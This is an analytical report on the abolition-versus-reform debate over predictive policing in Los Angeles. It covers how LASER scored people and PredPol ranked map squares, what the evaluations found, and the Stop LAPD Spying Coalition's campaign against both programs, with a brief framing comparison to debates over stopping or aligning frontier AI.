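# Abolishing or reforming predictive policing, and whether the same split divides stopping from aligning frontier AI

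## What predictive policing is, and what it means to abolish or reform it

In predictive policing, police use past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and deploy officers accordingly. The data come mostly from police files: the times and addresses of reported burglaries and car thefts, records of arrests and street stops, and lists of suspected gang members. Software or an analyst turns these files into a forecast, which commanders use to decide where to send patrol cars or whom officers should look for. Police forces in the United States, China, India and several European countries have tried some version of predictive policing.

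*Carceral AI is here. It's time to fight back*, an essay in Inquest, a magazine about ending mass incarceration, defines predictive policing as forecasting where crimes may happen and who might be involved. The first kind, place-based prediction, typically produces a map with a few small squares where the software forecasts crime. The second, person-based prediction, scores individuals and produces a list of names. Extra patrols affect everyone who lives in or walks through a marked square, while a high score follows one person, who may never learn of it.

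Police in Los Angeles, the second-largest city in the United States, used predictions about both people and places. Operation LASER, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ran from 2011 to 2019, scored people and marked zones for extra policing. PredPol, commercial software the department used from 2011 to 2020, marked small squares on a map. Its maker later renamed it Geolitica. A board of five civilians, the Los Angeles Police Commission, sets the LAPD's policies, and an Inspector General who answers to the commission audits the department's work. In March 2019, the Inspector General published a review of LASER and PredPol ("the 2019 audit").

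The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group formed in 2011, fought to end both programs. It built its base in Skid Row, a poor downtown district with many unhoused people and an exceptionally heavy police presence. The coalition aims to end police surveillance and policing itself. In LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*, a profile based on a conversation with two members, Hamid Khan said "we are not here to reform the system". The group avoids lawsuits and legislation. It holds street conversations and town halls (the first, in 2012, drew more than 250 people), and its members spend months reading police records together.

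Some people want to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Others work on alignment, research and training meant to make an AI system act as its makers or users intend, or by good values. This split resembles the one between abolishing and reforming predictive policing. Whether it is the same split depends on what "abolish" and "reform" mean, and both words have several meanings in the literature on police and prisons.

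### Abolition, reform and the steps in between

To reform something is to improve it or rid it of faults, which is how the legal scholar Daniel Fryer uses the word in *Reforming Abolition*. In policing, reform means changing a tool or an institution so that it does its job better, more fairly or under closer supervision. Predictive policing was itself introduced as a reform in this sense. According to Inquest, LASER and PredPol came with promises of more accountable and more efficient policing, so making PredPol fairer would mean reforming an earlier reform.

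Abolition means ending a tool or an institution instead of improving it. With something as large as the police or the prison system, writers disagree about how much has to end and how soon. In *The Politics of Abolition* (1974), the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen drew on Scandinavian pressure groups and prison strikes to write about political action aimed at abolishing a repressive social system. In *The Abolitionist Stance* (2008), he reduced the idea to an attitude of saying "no", though he did not expect a "no" to prisons to succeed in his time. An abolitionist in this sense declines to spend effort on refining what exists and is suspicious when someone calls a part of the system necessary. Partial abolitions can succeed, though. Norway abolished its youth prisons and its forced labor system, and the number of people it locked up dropped. Mathiesen also warned that some things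 abolished in the past had returned in another form.

Some definitions are stricter than this one and others are looser. McLeod (2015) defines abolition as gradually emptying prisons while other kinds of regulation take over from criminal law. Fryer finds this the most promising version but reports that Allegra McLeod has since disowned the article as too guarded. The organizers Mariame Kaba and Rachel Herzing hold the stricter view that incarceration is never a just response to harm between people. Fryer also quotes a podcast host with a much looser definition, who considers anyone kind, caring and empathetic to be an abolitionist already. Because the label covers such different views, a listener learns little from it until the speaker says what should end.

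Abolitionists who accept partial steps need a way to tell which ones lead toward abolition. Amna Akbar (2023), following Mathiesen, writes in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy* that working for reforms can corrupt or smother the long-term aim, while refusing them can leave a movement unable to act. The usual answer to this problem comes from a book about workers and capitalism.

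André Gorz, an Austrian-French social theorist, published *Strategy for Labor* in French in 1964 and in English in 1967. In it, he argued against social democrats, who expected elections and bargaining to remedy the harms of capitalism, and communists, who were still waiting for it to collapse. He defined a reformist reform as one that subordinates its objectives to what is rational and practicable within a given system. A non-reformist reform is still a partial change, but it is based on human needs and what ought to be possible, and is not limited to what the existing system can accommodate. Gorz thought it pointless to demand measures that would end capitalism at once, because workers lacked the power to impose them.

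Engler and Engler (2021), in *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, concede that precise standards are hard to find in Gorz's work, but they find recurring themes. Supporters have to treat the demand as one step in a longer struggle. How they win it matters as much as what it contains, so a raise won through a bitter strike differs from the same raise granted by an employer. Once made, the change should also shift power from elites to ordinary people. Gorz's own example was a plan for 500,000 housing units, which he was willing to call anti-capitalist if it meant expropriating the landowners and building the homes as a public service. Otherwise, the same number of homes could suit capitalism well.

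The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore applied the idea of non-reformist reform to prison abolition, where it covers changes that reduce the reach of criminalization instead of extending it. Akbar, a law professor, defines such a reform in two parts. It aims to undermine an existing political, economic and social order while pointing toward a different one, and it draws on and adds to the strength and organization of the people fighting for it. A policy that experts draft and officials adopt without organized people behind it fails the second part, even if its content is radical.

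Critical Resistance, an abolitionist collective formed in 1997, has a more practical version. In its chart of police reforms, Critical Resistance (2022) puts four questions to each proposal. Does it

- cut the money that goes to the police?
- challenge the belief that police make people safer?
- take away tools, tactics or technology?
- shrink the scale of policing?

More training, community policing and civilian review boards all fail the collective's test. Prosecuting officers who kill also fails because, in the collective's view, trials present those officers as exceptions and treat prison as justice. The measures that pass include capping overtime pay, withholding pensions from officers involved in excessive force and reducing the size of the force. The collective allows that a review board with real power to take away police tools would be different, but says none has ever existed despite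 more than fifty years of organizing for one.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a recession forces a city to lay off a tenth of its officers. The answer to Critical Resistance's questions about money and scale would be yes, but Gorz and Akbar would see little value in the cut, since nobody fought for it and nobody is stronger afterward. A long neighborhood campaign for a review board, by contrast, may build the kind of organization Akbar has in mind while failing the test in Critical Resistance's chart.

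Ben Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, applied Gorz's distinction to the people who build predictive tools. Data scientists judge their work by accuracy and efficiency, which only measure how well a system meets its existing goals, so almost everything they propose is a reformist reform. Green compares this habit to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best step available nearby and so can get stuck before reaching a better solution further away.

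His example is bail. Many US courts make defendants pay to go free before trial, which keeps poor people in jail. One remedy replaces the payment with a score that estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Another ends cash bail and pretrial detention. Both are partial responses to the same injustice, but the first rests on the view that detention is fine if courts choose the right people for it, and the second on the view that detention is wrong. Better statistics cannot settle that disagreement. Green objects that data scientists compare a tool with the status quo and leave out other possible reforms, which for predictive policing would include sending fewer officers or sending someone other than an officer. He does not rule out algorithms, and he accepts that reformist reforms have value under the right conditions.

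### Ending the tool and ending the institution

Green's bail example concerns a practice, whereas predictive policing involves a tool that can be separated from the institution using it, and arguments about one often turn into arguments about the other. In the essay excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *Woke AI won't save us*, the journalist Ali Breland described a rift over police technologies such as facial recognition. An "inclusion" camp wanted more diverse training data and developers, while an "abolition" camp wanted to outlaw the technology. The second camp wanted to abolish the tool, but its reason, as Breland reports it, concerns the police: any technology will serve oppressive purposes while communities of color live under oppressive policing. That reason is grounds for objecting to much more than software, whereas someone who only thinks the forecasts are poor could ban them without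 changing the police.

Asking the two questions separately gives four positions, and each has someone who holds it.

| | End or shrink policing | Keep policing |
|---|---|---|
| **End the tool** | The coalition | Cities that banned predictive policing, such as Santa Cruz, California |
| **Keep the tool** | Peter Salib, a legal scholar | PredPol's developers |

The coalition treats a program like PredPol as one product of a larger system that includes other agencies, companies, property developers and universities. Shakeer Rahman, the other coalition member in the LSE profile, argued that campaigning against a single program encourages officials to agree, drop the program and return with a replacement built to withstand the same criticism. The Santa Cruz city council banned predictive policing in 2020 but kept the police department. PredPol's developers wanted to keep both and fix faults in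 the forecasts. Salib would use algorithms to direct policing and imprisonment so that a city could cut both as far as possible without an unacceptable rise in serious crime.

People who agree on one question can disagree on the other. The coalition and a city council may support the same ban but want quite different things after it passes. The coalition and Salib both want much less policing, but Salib would get there with the kind of tool the coalition exists to dismantle. Salib stops short of ending the police, so Kaba and Herzing would hardly call the plan abolition, though it resembles McLeod's gradual version in some ways. Fryer sees the same pattern in the prison debate, where left-wing radicals attack progressive reformers and ally with right-wing libertarians who want to end the penal system for different reasons.

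The grid also shows where the sides address different questions. The Inquest essay grants that less biased software can sometimes reduce harm, but objects that a search for fairer software takes for granted both the use of such software and the policing it serves. A developer who replies with a more accurate model doesn't address that objection.

### Five hard cases

The table below applies Critical Resistance's four questions to five measures. The answers for body cameras come from the collective's own chart. The chart does not cover the other four measures, so the answers for those are this report's.

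| Measure | Less money? | Challenges belief in police? | Fewer tools? | Less policing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | No | No | No | No |
| Narrower scoring rule | No | No | No | Only if fewer people are on the list |
| Mandatory audit | No | Depends on who uses it | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Temporary moratorium | Perhaps | Depends on the terms for lifting it | For a while | Uncertain |
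| Permanent ban | Only if the budget falls too | Depends on the reasons given | Yes | Only if patrols fall too |

Body cameras are the easy case because they cost money, add equipment and, Critical Resistance argues, feed the idea that policing is safe when officers do it properly. The collective adds that officers can switch the cameras off and that the footage is often used for surveillance, though the chart includes no figures for either claim. Because the chart's questions measure movement toward abolition rather than reduction in harm today, a person could agree with every answer in the row and still want the cameras, believing they make officers less violent.

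Suppose a police department scores people partly on how often officers have stopped them, then decides to count only convictions for violence. This change is reformist by Gorz's definition, because the purpose of the score stays the same. Its effect on the scale of policing depends on how the department chooses whom to watch, which the new rule may not specify. If the department watches everyone above a certain score, it will watch fewer people. If it watches the twenty highest scorers in each district, it will watch different people but just as many of them.

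A mandatory audit is harder to classify, and the closest discussion of it concerns courts. Zohra Ahmed's *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform* considers a campaign for stenographers in grand jury hearings, the closed proceedings in which US prosecutors seek charges. The campaign fails the usual criteria for a non-reformist reform because it puts money into criminal courts. HEARD, a group that works with deaf and disabled people facing criminal charges, asks courts for interpreters, which also costs money, but it does so to help those people organize against the system. Ahmed counts that as potentially non-reformist. She also helped start a program in New York that placed volunteer observers in courtrooms. The observers became politicized, while judges and lawyers got used to them.

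The coalition's practice fits this account. It refuses to campaign for transparency, but its research relies on public records it has requested from the authorities. An audit that ends in recommendations helps the police run the program better, but people who want to end the program can use the same audit as evidence against it. The audit's wording does not determine how it will be used, and people in Los Angeles still dispute how much the 2019 audit contributed to the end of the programs.

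A moratorium halts predictive policing for a limited time, and its meaning depends mostly on the terms for lifting it. Halting forecasts until the vendor shows they are unbiased implies that unbiased forecasts would be acceptable, which is the reformer's position with a delay. Halting them for two years does not imply this, but it does not specify what happens in the third year. Either halt could become permanent if the contract lapses and the analysts move to other work, or it could give the vendor time to return with a better product, and no one can tell which will happen on the day of the vote.

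A permanent ban abolishes the tool but may change the institution very little. Money that paid for software licenses can go to overtime, and officers who no longer follow a map of forecasts still have shifts to work. Mathiesen's warning about abolitions that return in another form applies here, as does Rahman's. The reasons for the ban also matter. A council that bans the software because it is inaccurate leaves the belief in police untouched, and the next vendor could meet its objection with more accurate software.

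### Where the test gives no answer

One problem is that the four questions are not weighted, so a measure that gets two yeses and two noes has no verdict. California's Proposition 47, a ballot measure that reclassified some felonies as misdemeanors, shrank the prison system by leading to the resentencing and release of almost 4,700 people within three years. Gilmore still opposed it because it reinforced the idea that some people deserve to be locked up. Fryer, who describes this case, finds it hard to see why anyone should withhold relief from people now in prison for the sake of a goal that many abolitionists say they may never reach.

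The same demand can be both abolitionist and reformist. Akbar imagines a coalition that wants to cut a multibillion-dollar police budget by five percent. Its abolitionist members see the cut as a first step toward having no police, while its reformist members hope it will return the police to a proper, somewhat smaller role and restore their legitimacy. Akbar concludes that the demand is non-reformist only to the extent that people pursue it as a step in a larger struggle. She leaves such judgments to movements, which know the local balance of power better than a law professor does. An outsider therefore cannot classify a measure just by reading it.

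Fryer concludes that the phrase replaces one elusive term with another. Ending cash bail works against pretrial detention, but it may also make a prison sentence after a guilty plea look more legitimate. Requiring officers to carry their own liability insurance might restrain them or improve their public image. One could argue that almost any change short of complete elimination helps sustain what remains. Ahmed's defense of the idea is more modest than the definitions suggest. Law students often ask her why a movement cannot make courts fairer now and dismantle them later. She answers that time and energy are limited, and that the distinction forces people to decide how to use them.

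## How the Los Angeles programs chose people and places, and whether they cut crime

LASER ranked people with a checklist that an officer could add up by hand. PredPol ranked squares on a map with a statistical model borrowed from earthquake research. Commanders used both rankings to direct officers between calls. Each program's designers reported that it reduced crime, but their studies provide stronger evidence that the extra patrols helped than that the scores or forecasts did.

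### How LASER chose people

The LAPD designed Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, with Justice & Security Strategies, a private research firm. Federal grants paid for most of it. The program began in September 2011 in Newton, a police division with about 150,000 residents and, by the department's count, 44 active gangs. *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, a report by the designers for the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funded them, compares the program to laser surgery. Police would remove violent offenders from a neighborhood as a surgeon removes a tumor, with little harm to the people around them.

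The 2019 audit, published as the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), describes the procedure, which had spread to 16 of the city's 21 divisions by then. In each division, a small team of officers and analysts read the day's arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in after stopping and questioning someone. The team looked for violence and guns. When a name stood out, an analyst did a "work-up", which meant pulling the person's history from Palantir, software that searches many police databases at once, and adding up points. Under the original rules, a person got

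- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record
- 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years.

The department's documents never defined "quality contact." Staff told the auditors that it meant a field interview card about an incident involving a gun.

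The four 5-point items add up to at most 20, so any points above 20 had to come from contacts. In Newton's first ranking, the highest scorer had 31 points and everyone in the top ten had more than 25. The highest scorer must therefore have had at least 11 quality contacts in two years, and the others in the top ten at least six each.

In 2017, the department changed two of the items to count events from the past two years. A person got 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in that period, rather than a flat 5 points for a violent record, and 5 points for each incident involving a gun, rather than a flat 5 points for a handgun arrest.

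Suppose a man is on probation and police have recorded him as a gang member. Officers arrested him with a handgun four years ago. In the past two years they have arrested him three times for aggravated assault, never with a gun, and have questioned him six times after shootings nearby.

| | Original rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On probation | 5 | 5 |
| Handgun arrest four years ago | 5 | 0 |
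| Three recent arrests for assault | 5 | 15 |
| Six quality contacts | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **26** | **31** |
| **Total after one more contact** | **27** | **32** |

His old handgun arrest no longer counts under the 2017 rules, but each recent assault arrest does, so his total rises. The written rules did not specify how to treat arrests that prosecutors rejected or that ended without a conviction.

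Each additional contact added one point under either set of rules. Because the program listed the 12 highest scorers in each division, one point could put a person on the list in place of someone else. Officers could create a contact by stopping a person without charging them with anything, and five contacts counted as much as an arrest for assault. Officers were also looking out for people on the list, so a high score could lead to more contacts and an even higher score.

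Department guidance called for each division to keep at least 12 names at all times and, from 2017, another five to ten as backups. The minimum was the same no matter how much violent crime a division had.

For each person on the list, an analyst produced a Chronic Offender Bulletin with a photograph, home address, nickname, arrest history, gang affiliation, vehicles and recent police contacts. Each bulletin took about an hour at first, and three to five minutes once the team had Palantir. Officers saw the bulletins at roll call and on the computers in their cars. The City Attorney's office supplied a standard warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest. But other program guidance suggested that officers who saw someone on the list "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate".

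The division's commander assigned each person to a unit, such as patrol or the gang detail, which had to report back every two weeks. The department suggested sending the person a letter, checking for outstanding warrants and parole or probation violations, and knocking on their door to tell them about services. The program originally aimed to get people off the streets, presumably by arresting them, while later documents put more weight on deterrence. Practice varied so much that two of the eight divisions the auditors visited did not use the points at all.

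### How LASER chose places

Analysts chose LASER's zones in Newton by mapping six years of gun crimes, arrests and emergency calls, then drawing boxes around the densest clusters. Four of the five original zones were business corridors along major streets. The fifth followed the boundary of an area the city had singled out for anti-gang work in 1995. When other divisions adopted the program, their commanders could accept, reject or resize the zones that analysts proposed. A zone lasted at least nine months, after which the division could keep or replace it, depending on how much crime was still happening there. The department had 40 zones in December 2018.

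Within a zone, officers used their own experience, with no formula, to pick "anchor points", specific places they thought were connected to nearby crimes. Most were shops, restaurants and other businesses, but they also included parks and a few homeless encampments. Suggested responses included eviction, conditions on business permits and changes to the physical layout.

When patrol officers were not answering calls, they were to spend time visibly in the zone at the hours when its crimes tended to occur. GPS devices in most patrol cars recorded this time, which the department called "dosage".

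LASER therefore involved little statistical forecasting. Its zones were based on the assumption that gun crime would continue where it had been concentrated. The designers described the items in the points system as known risk factors, but the uniform weight of 5 points looks more like a judgment than an estimate from data.

### How PredPol ranked map squares

Place-based prediction starts from the observation that crime is concentrated in certain places, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). PredPol's founders also used the observation that crimes cluster in time. After one burglary, the risk of another nearby rises for a while. Seismologists use what statisticians call a self-exciting model for a similar pattern, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of aftershocks.

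Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the version that Los Angeles tested. It divides the map into squares of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block. For each square, the expected rate of crime at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where

- λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in that square at time t
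- μ is the background rate, estimated from the past year of crimes in the square, which does not change from one day to the next
- tᵢ is the time of a past crime in the square, and Σ means adding up one term for each of those crimes
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off
- ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades, with an average delay of 1/ω days between a crime and one it sets off.

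Suppose that μ is 0.05 crimes a day, θ is 0.3, ω is 0.2, and the only recent crime in the square was a burglary two days ago. The burglary initially added θ × ω = 0.06 crimes a day to the expected rate. After two days, this has shrunk by a factor of exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, to 0.04. Adding the background rate gives λ = 0.09 crimes a day, so the burglary has raised the expected rate from one crime every 20 days to one every 11 days. Ten days after the burglary, the extra risk would be down to 0.008 crimes a day, and the expected rate would be almost back to its background level.

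At a rate of 0.09 crimes a day, this square has about a 4 percent chance of a crime during a 12-hour shift. Even if the model were exactly right, officers who went there would find nothing to interrupt on more than 95 percent of such shifts. A square with no recent crimes but a background rate of 0.10 would rank higher.

Nobody knows which crimes set off which others, so the software estimates this along with μ, θ and ω. It starts with guesses for the three values and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime belongs to the background or is an aftershock of an earlier crime. If another burglary happened now in the example square, the model would assign it a 55 percent probability of belonging to the background (0.05 out of 0.09) and a 45 percent probability of being an aftershock of the earlier one. The software then recalculates all three values from these probabilities. For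 example, the new θ is the expected number of aftershocks divided by the total number of crimes. It repeats the two steps until the values barely change. "Aftershock" is a statistical label and does not require evidence that the same burglar came back.

In the trial, the software reran these calculations at 4 a.m. every day and marked the 20 highest-ranked squares in each division. In the Southwest division, 97 percent of the marked squares were the same the next day, and 62 percent were the same a month later. The human analysts' choices changed much faster, with 27 percent the same the next day and 3 percent after a month. Most of the algorithm's squares were therefore places with a long record of crime, and the aftershock part of the formula made a smaller difference.

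During the trial, Los Angeles gave the software data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. By the 2019 audit, the department used PredPol only for vehicle crimes, and the software drew on ten years of data. It used the type, place, date and time of each crime, and no information about individuals. Officers free between calls received "missions" to go to a marked square and be visible. During the trial, supervisors encouraged them to "get in the box" and let them choose their tactics. The average visit in the trial lasted 20 minutes, but the auditors found that most visits in January 2019 lasted less than one minute.

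### What the Newton studies found

The designers of LASER first evaluated it with an interrupted time series, which compares results after a program begins with the trend before it. They used monthly crime figures for Newton and 18 other divisions from January 2006 to June 2012, including ten months after the launch. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance report, Newton had 5.4 fewer violent crimes a month than expected from the earlier trend, and homicides fell by an additional 22.6 percent a month. Gun crime, the program's main target, did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

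The report cites the absence of similar declines elsewhere as strong evidence that LASER was responsible. According to a footnote, however, the analysis found four such declines in other divisions, which the researchers examined and dismissed as statistical artifacts.

A second study is more useful because it separates the two halves of the program, the list of offenders and the extra patrols. The list covered all of Newton, but only some of its reporting districts, small areas similar to police beats, were in the zones that got extra patrols. *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013) compared both groups of districts with districts in seven other divisions. Gun crime fell by an additional 7.2 percent a month in districts with both the list and the patrols, according to the *Neighborhood* entry in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, an online catalogue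 of policing research. In districts with the list alone, the drop was 2 percent and not statistically significant, according to the catalogue's *Individuals* entry.

So there is no good evidence that scoring people reduced gun crime by itself. The list might still have helped where officers were also patrolling, but Uchida and Swatt could not test this because every zone got both. The simpler explanation is that the patrols reduced gun crime. They added only about eight hours of police time a day across all five zones.

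Gun crime might also have fallen in the zones anyway. Analysts had chosen those places because they had a lot of gun crime, and unusually high numbers tend to come down later. Uchida and Swatt both worked for Justice & Security Strategies, which had helped design LASER and received about $413,000 of the grant money. The Inspector General's office knew of no later study of the program, in Newton or the divisions that copied it.

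By August 2012, police had arrested 87 of the first 124 offenders on Newton's list. That is weak evidence of whether the list worked, because the team had selected people with long police records and then asked officers to look for them. Many arrests were likely whether or not they prevented any shootings.

### What the PredPol trial found

Mohler and colleagues ran a better-designed test in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm independently selected squares, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The maps differed only in where the squares were, and neither officers nor commanders knew about the two conditions. Officers received the algorithm's squares on 249 days and the analysts' on 261.

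The researchers measured accuracy by counting the crimes in squares that had not been given to officers. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7 percent of the targeted crimes, the analyst's contained 2.1 percent, and randomly chosen squares would have contained about 1 percent. The algorithm was also more accurate than the analyst in two districts of Kent, England, by 9.8 percent to 6.8 percent in one and 6.8 percent to 4.0 percent in the other.

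The algorithm's clear advantage may have little to do with aftershocks. The Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the previous seven days, while the algorithm had a year of data. An analyst with a map of the past year's crimes might have done about as well. The paper cites earlier work in which similar models beat maps of long-term hot spots, but the trial did not make that comparison.

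The trial's best-known result is that patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent. The researchers based this figure on how the number of crimes in a whole division varied with the minutes officers spent in the marked squares, not on a comparison of crime on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. On the algorithm's days, every additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the estimated 58.2 if nobody had patrolled the squares. On the analysts' days, the estimated effect was a little under half as large and was not statistically significant.

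The 7.4 percent is thus the estimated benefit of patrolling the algorithm's squares over not directing patrols. The trial offers only weak evidence that using the algorithm prevents more crime than using an analyst. In Foothill, there were 346 targeted crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9, respectively. The two estimated effects differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The algorithm was better than the analyst at locating crime, but it is still unclear whether it was better at preventing it.

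Using patrol time to measure the effect is also a problem, because the researchers randomized the maps but not how long officers spent in the squares, which depended on how busy they were. Officers have more time to visit squares on quiet days, when there is also less crime, so some of the apparent effect of patrols may just reflect how quiet the day was.

Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, including George Mohler and P. J. Brantingham, who co-founded the company. The other two worked for the LAPD and the Kent police. The paper discloses these ties, and the random assignment and identical maps limited how far anyone could influence the results. But no independent team has a comparable result for PredPol in Los Angeles, and the 2019 audit could not determine from the LAPD's data whether the software reduced crime.

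### Tests in other cities

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but say they never used it to direct patrols, so its forecasts can be checked without the possibility that those patrols prevented the predicted crimes. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the technology news outlet The Markup, compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The match rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

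These rates sound worse than they are, because the software marked 80 squares a day in a city that had 336 of the relevant crimes in almost ten months, or just over one a day. Even if it had predicted every crime with one prediction each, more than 98 percent of its predictions would have been wrong. The share of crimes it predicted is more informative. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts it at 34 of the 336, or 10 percent, which The Markup considered slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That is a larger share than in Southwest, though the cities, crime types and square sizes differ too much for a direct comparison.

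An accurate forecast can still be of little use if officers already know what is in it. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department raised such concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime. The Markup asked 37 other departments whether they could point to an arrest that resulted directly from one of the predictions, and none could. This is limited evidence against the software, because the company claimed that visible patrols deter crime, and deterrence does not produce arrests.

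In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organization RAND ran a randomized evaluation of whether a predictive model built by the police department reduced crime. Areas where police used the model had no meaningful drop in property crime compared with similar areas where they did not, according to a 2026 review by R Street Institute, a think tank. Shreveport did not use PredPol's software, so the result counts more against place-based prediction in general than against PredPol.

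Chicago tried person-based prediction on a larger scale than LASER. In 2013, its police department drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence, and referred them to local commanders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to find suspects after shootings. LASER's designers intended its bulletins to be used partly in this way, to help solve current investigations.

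In a randomized trial in Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) reported that sending marked police cars to predicted squares was associated with a 31 percent reduction in expected property crime, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unmarked cars had no clear benefit.

The Philadelphia results are uncertain partly because trials in very small areas have low statistical power, a problem that *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) examines. The invented square from earlier has about 0.045 expected crimes per shift, so a patrol that cut that in half would prevent one crime every 44 shifts. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 shifts with the patrol and 1,000 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A trial that finds no significant effect in squares this small may therefore have missed a real one.

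### What newer reviews add

The evidence published since 2025 concerns the methods behind LASER and PredPol more than the two programs themselves. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, finds that results for place-based prediction are mixed and that more rigorous tests have found smaller effects. It still describes the approach as promising, provided that police departments use the tools carefully and confirm that they work. This conclusion favors reform, and it is consistent with the disappointing trials if one thinks a better tool is worth looking for.

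For person-based prediction, Burghart (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 29 studies of risk assessment tools used by police, covering 256,125 people. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later did what it was meant to predict, such as reoffending, than to one who did not. The pooled AUC was 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the researchers call poor to moderate. Studies led by a tool's own developers reported notably better performance than independent ones. This is a reason to discount the favorable findings from Los Angeles, where the designers did the main evaluations of both programs.

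The evidence for ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime, has become stronger. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2026) estimates that it reduces crime by 16 percent, a larger effect than previous reviews found. The chapter attributes the difference to a standard measure of effect size that gives misleading averages in studies of places. The 16 percent is not directly comparable to PredPol's 7.4 percent, because hot spots studies usually measure crime in the places police target, while the PredPol trial measured it across entire divisions.

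This helps explain the results in Newton, where gun crime fell only in districts that got extra patrols. It also makes buying forecasting software harder to justify, since a vendor has to show that its squares are better than the ones a department could pick from its own records. The most direct test would compare PredPol's squares with squares picked from a map of the past year's crimes, with officers spending equal time in each set. The Los Angeles trial instead compared PredPol's squares with the choices of analysts who mostly looked at the past week.

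## The campaign against the programs and why the police dropped them

The coalition formed in 2011 to fight a different program, Suspicious Activity Reporting. Under that program, local police file intelligence reports about ordinary behavior that might precede a terrorist attack, such as photographing a building or asking about opening hours. In *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), Hamid Khan, a founder of the coalition, traces the program to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the 9/11 Commission blamed government agencies for not sharing information.

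Before going public, the founders of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition spent six to eight months talking about surveillance with unhoused people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and others. Khan says these conversations moved the group away from the language of privacy and constitutional rights. It came to define surveillance as gathering information to cause harm. In *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities*, the coalition credits its organizing with shrinking Suspicious Activity Reporting, which it still wants to abolish.

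### Records requests and the 2018 report

When the coalition turned to LASER and PredPol, its members started with simple questions about who was paying for the programs, who staffed them, and what they were doing to people. One of the first documents they requested was the LAPD's application for the federal grant behind LASER. At meetings, Khan explained algorithms by comparing them to a milkshake machine, where people throw things in, something else comes out, and everyone forgets what went in.

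According to CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing, even after scrapping controversial program*, the coalition filed requests under California's public records law in 2017 and 2018, and the LAPD largely ignored them. The coalition generally avoids lawsuits, but it sued for these records in February 2018. The department then released hundreds of documents, including maps, patrol instructions and the October 2017 checklist for scoring people.

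In May 2018, the coalition published its findings in *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*. The report called for the abolition of policing instead of more transparency or oversight. It drew on the police documents, focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. The Intercept reported that 76 percent of the respondents said police never stopped them, while 2 percent said police stopped them at least 11 times a week. When asked how often police were around, one focus group member compared the question to being asked "how many times do I see a bird in the day".

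Two percent of 300 is six people, so the survey is weak evidence of how many residents police stop that often. It also measured police stops in general, so it could not separate the effect of LASER from that of ordinary patrols. The documents were more damaging because they came from the department itself. Dennis Kato, an LAPD deputy chief, confirmed to The Intercept that people stayed on the offender list if officers kept stopping them, and added, "I don't think it's an ideal system". He also said LASER would cover the whole city by early 2019.

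### The hearing and the suspended list

The Police Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing on July 24, 2018. The coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and the department's commanders gave presentations. In a later letter, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) credited one commissioner, Cynthia McClain-Hill, with demanding the hearing and the audit that followed.

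On August 14, the commissioners asked the Inspector General to review LASER, PredPol and ELUCD, a service that surveys the public about the police. The unanimous vote followed months of pressure from activists, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Officials Promise Review of Tech-Based Policing Methods*. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reported that the coalition had asked for the review.

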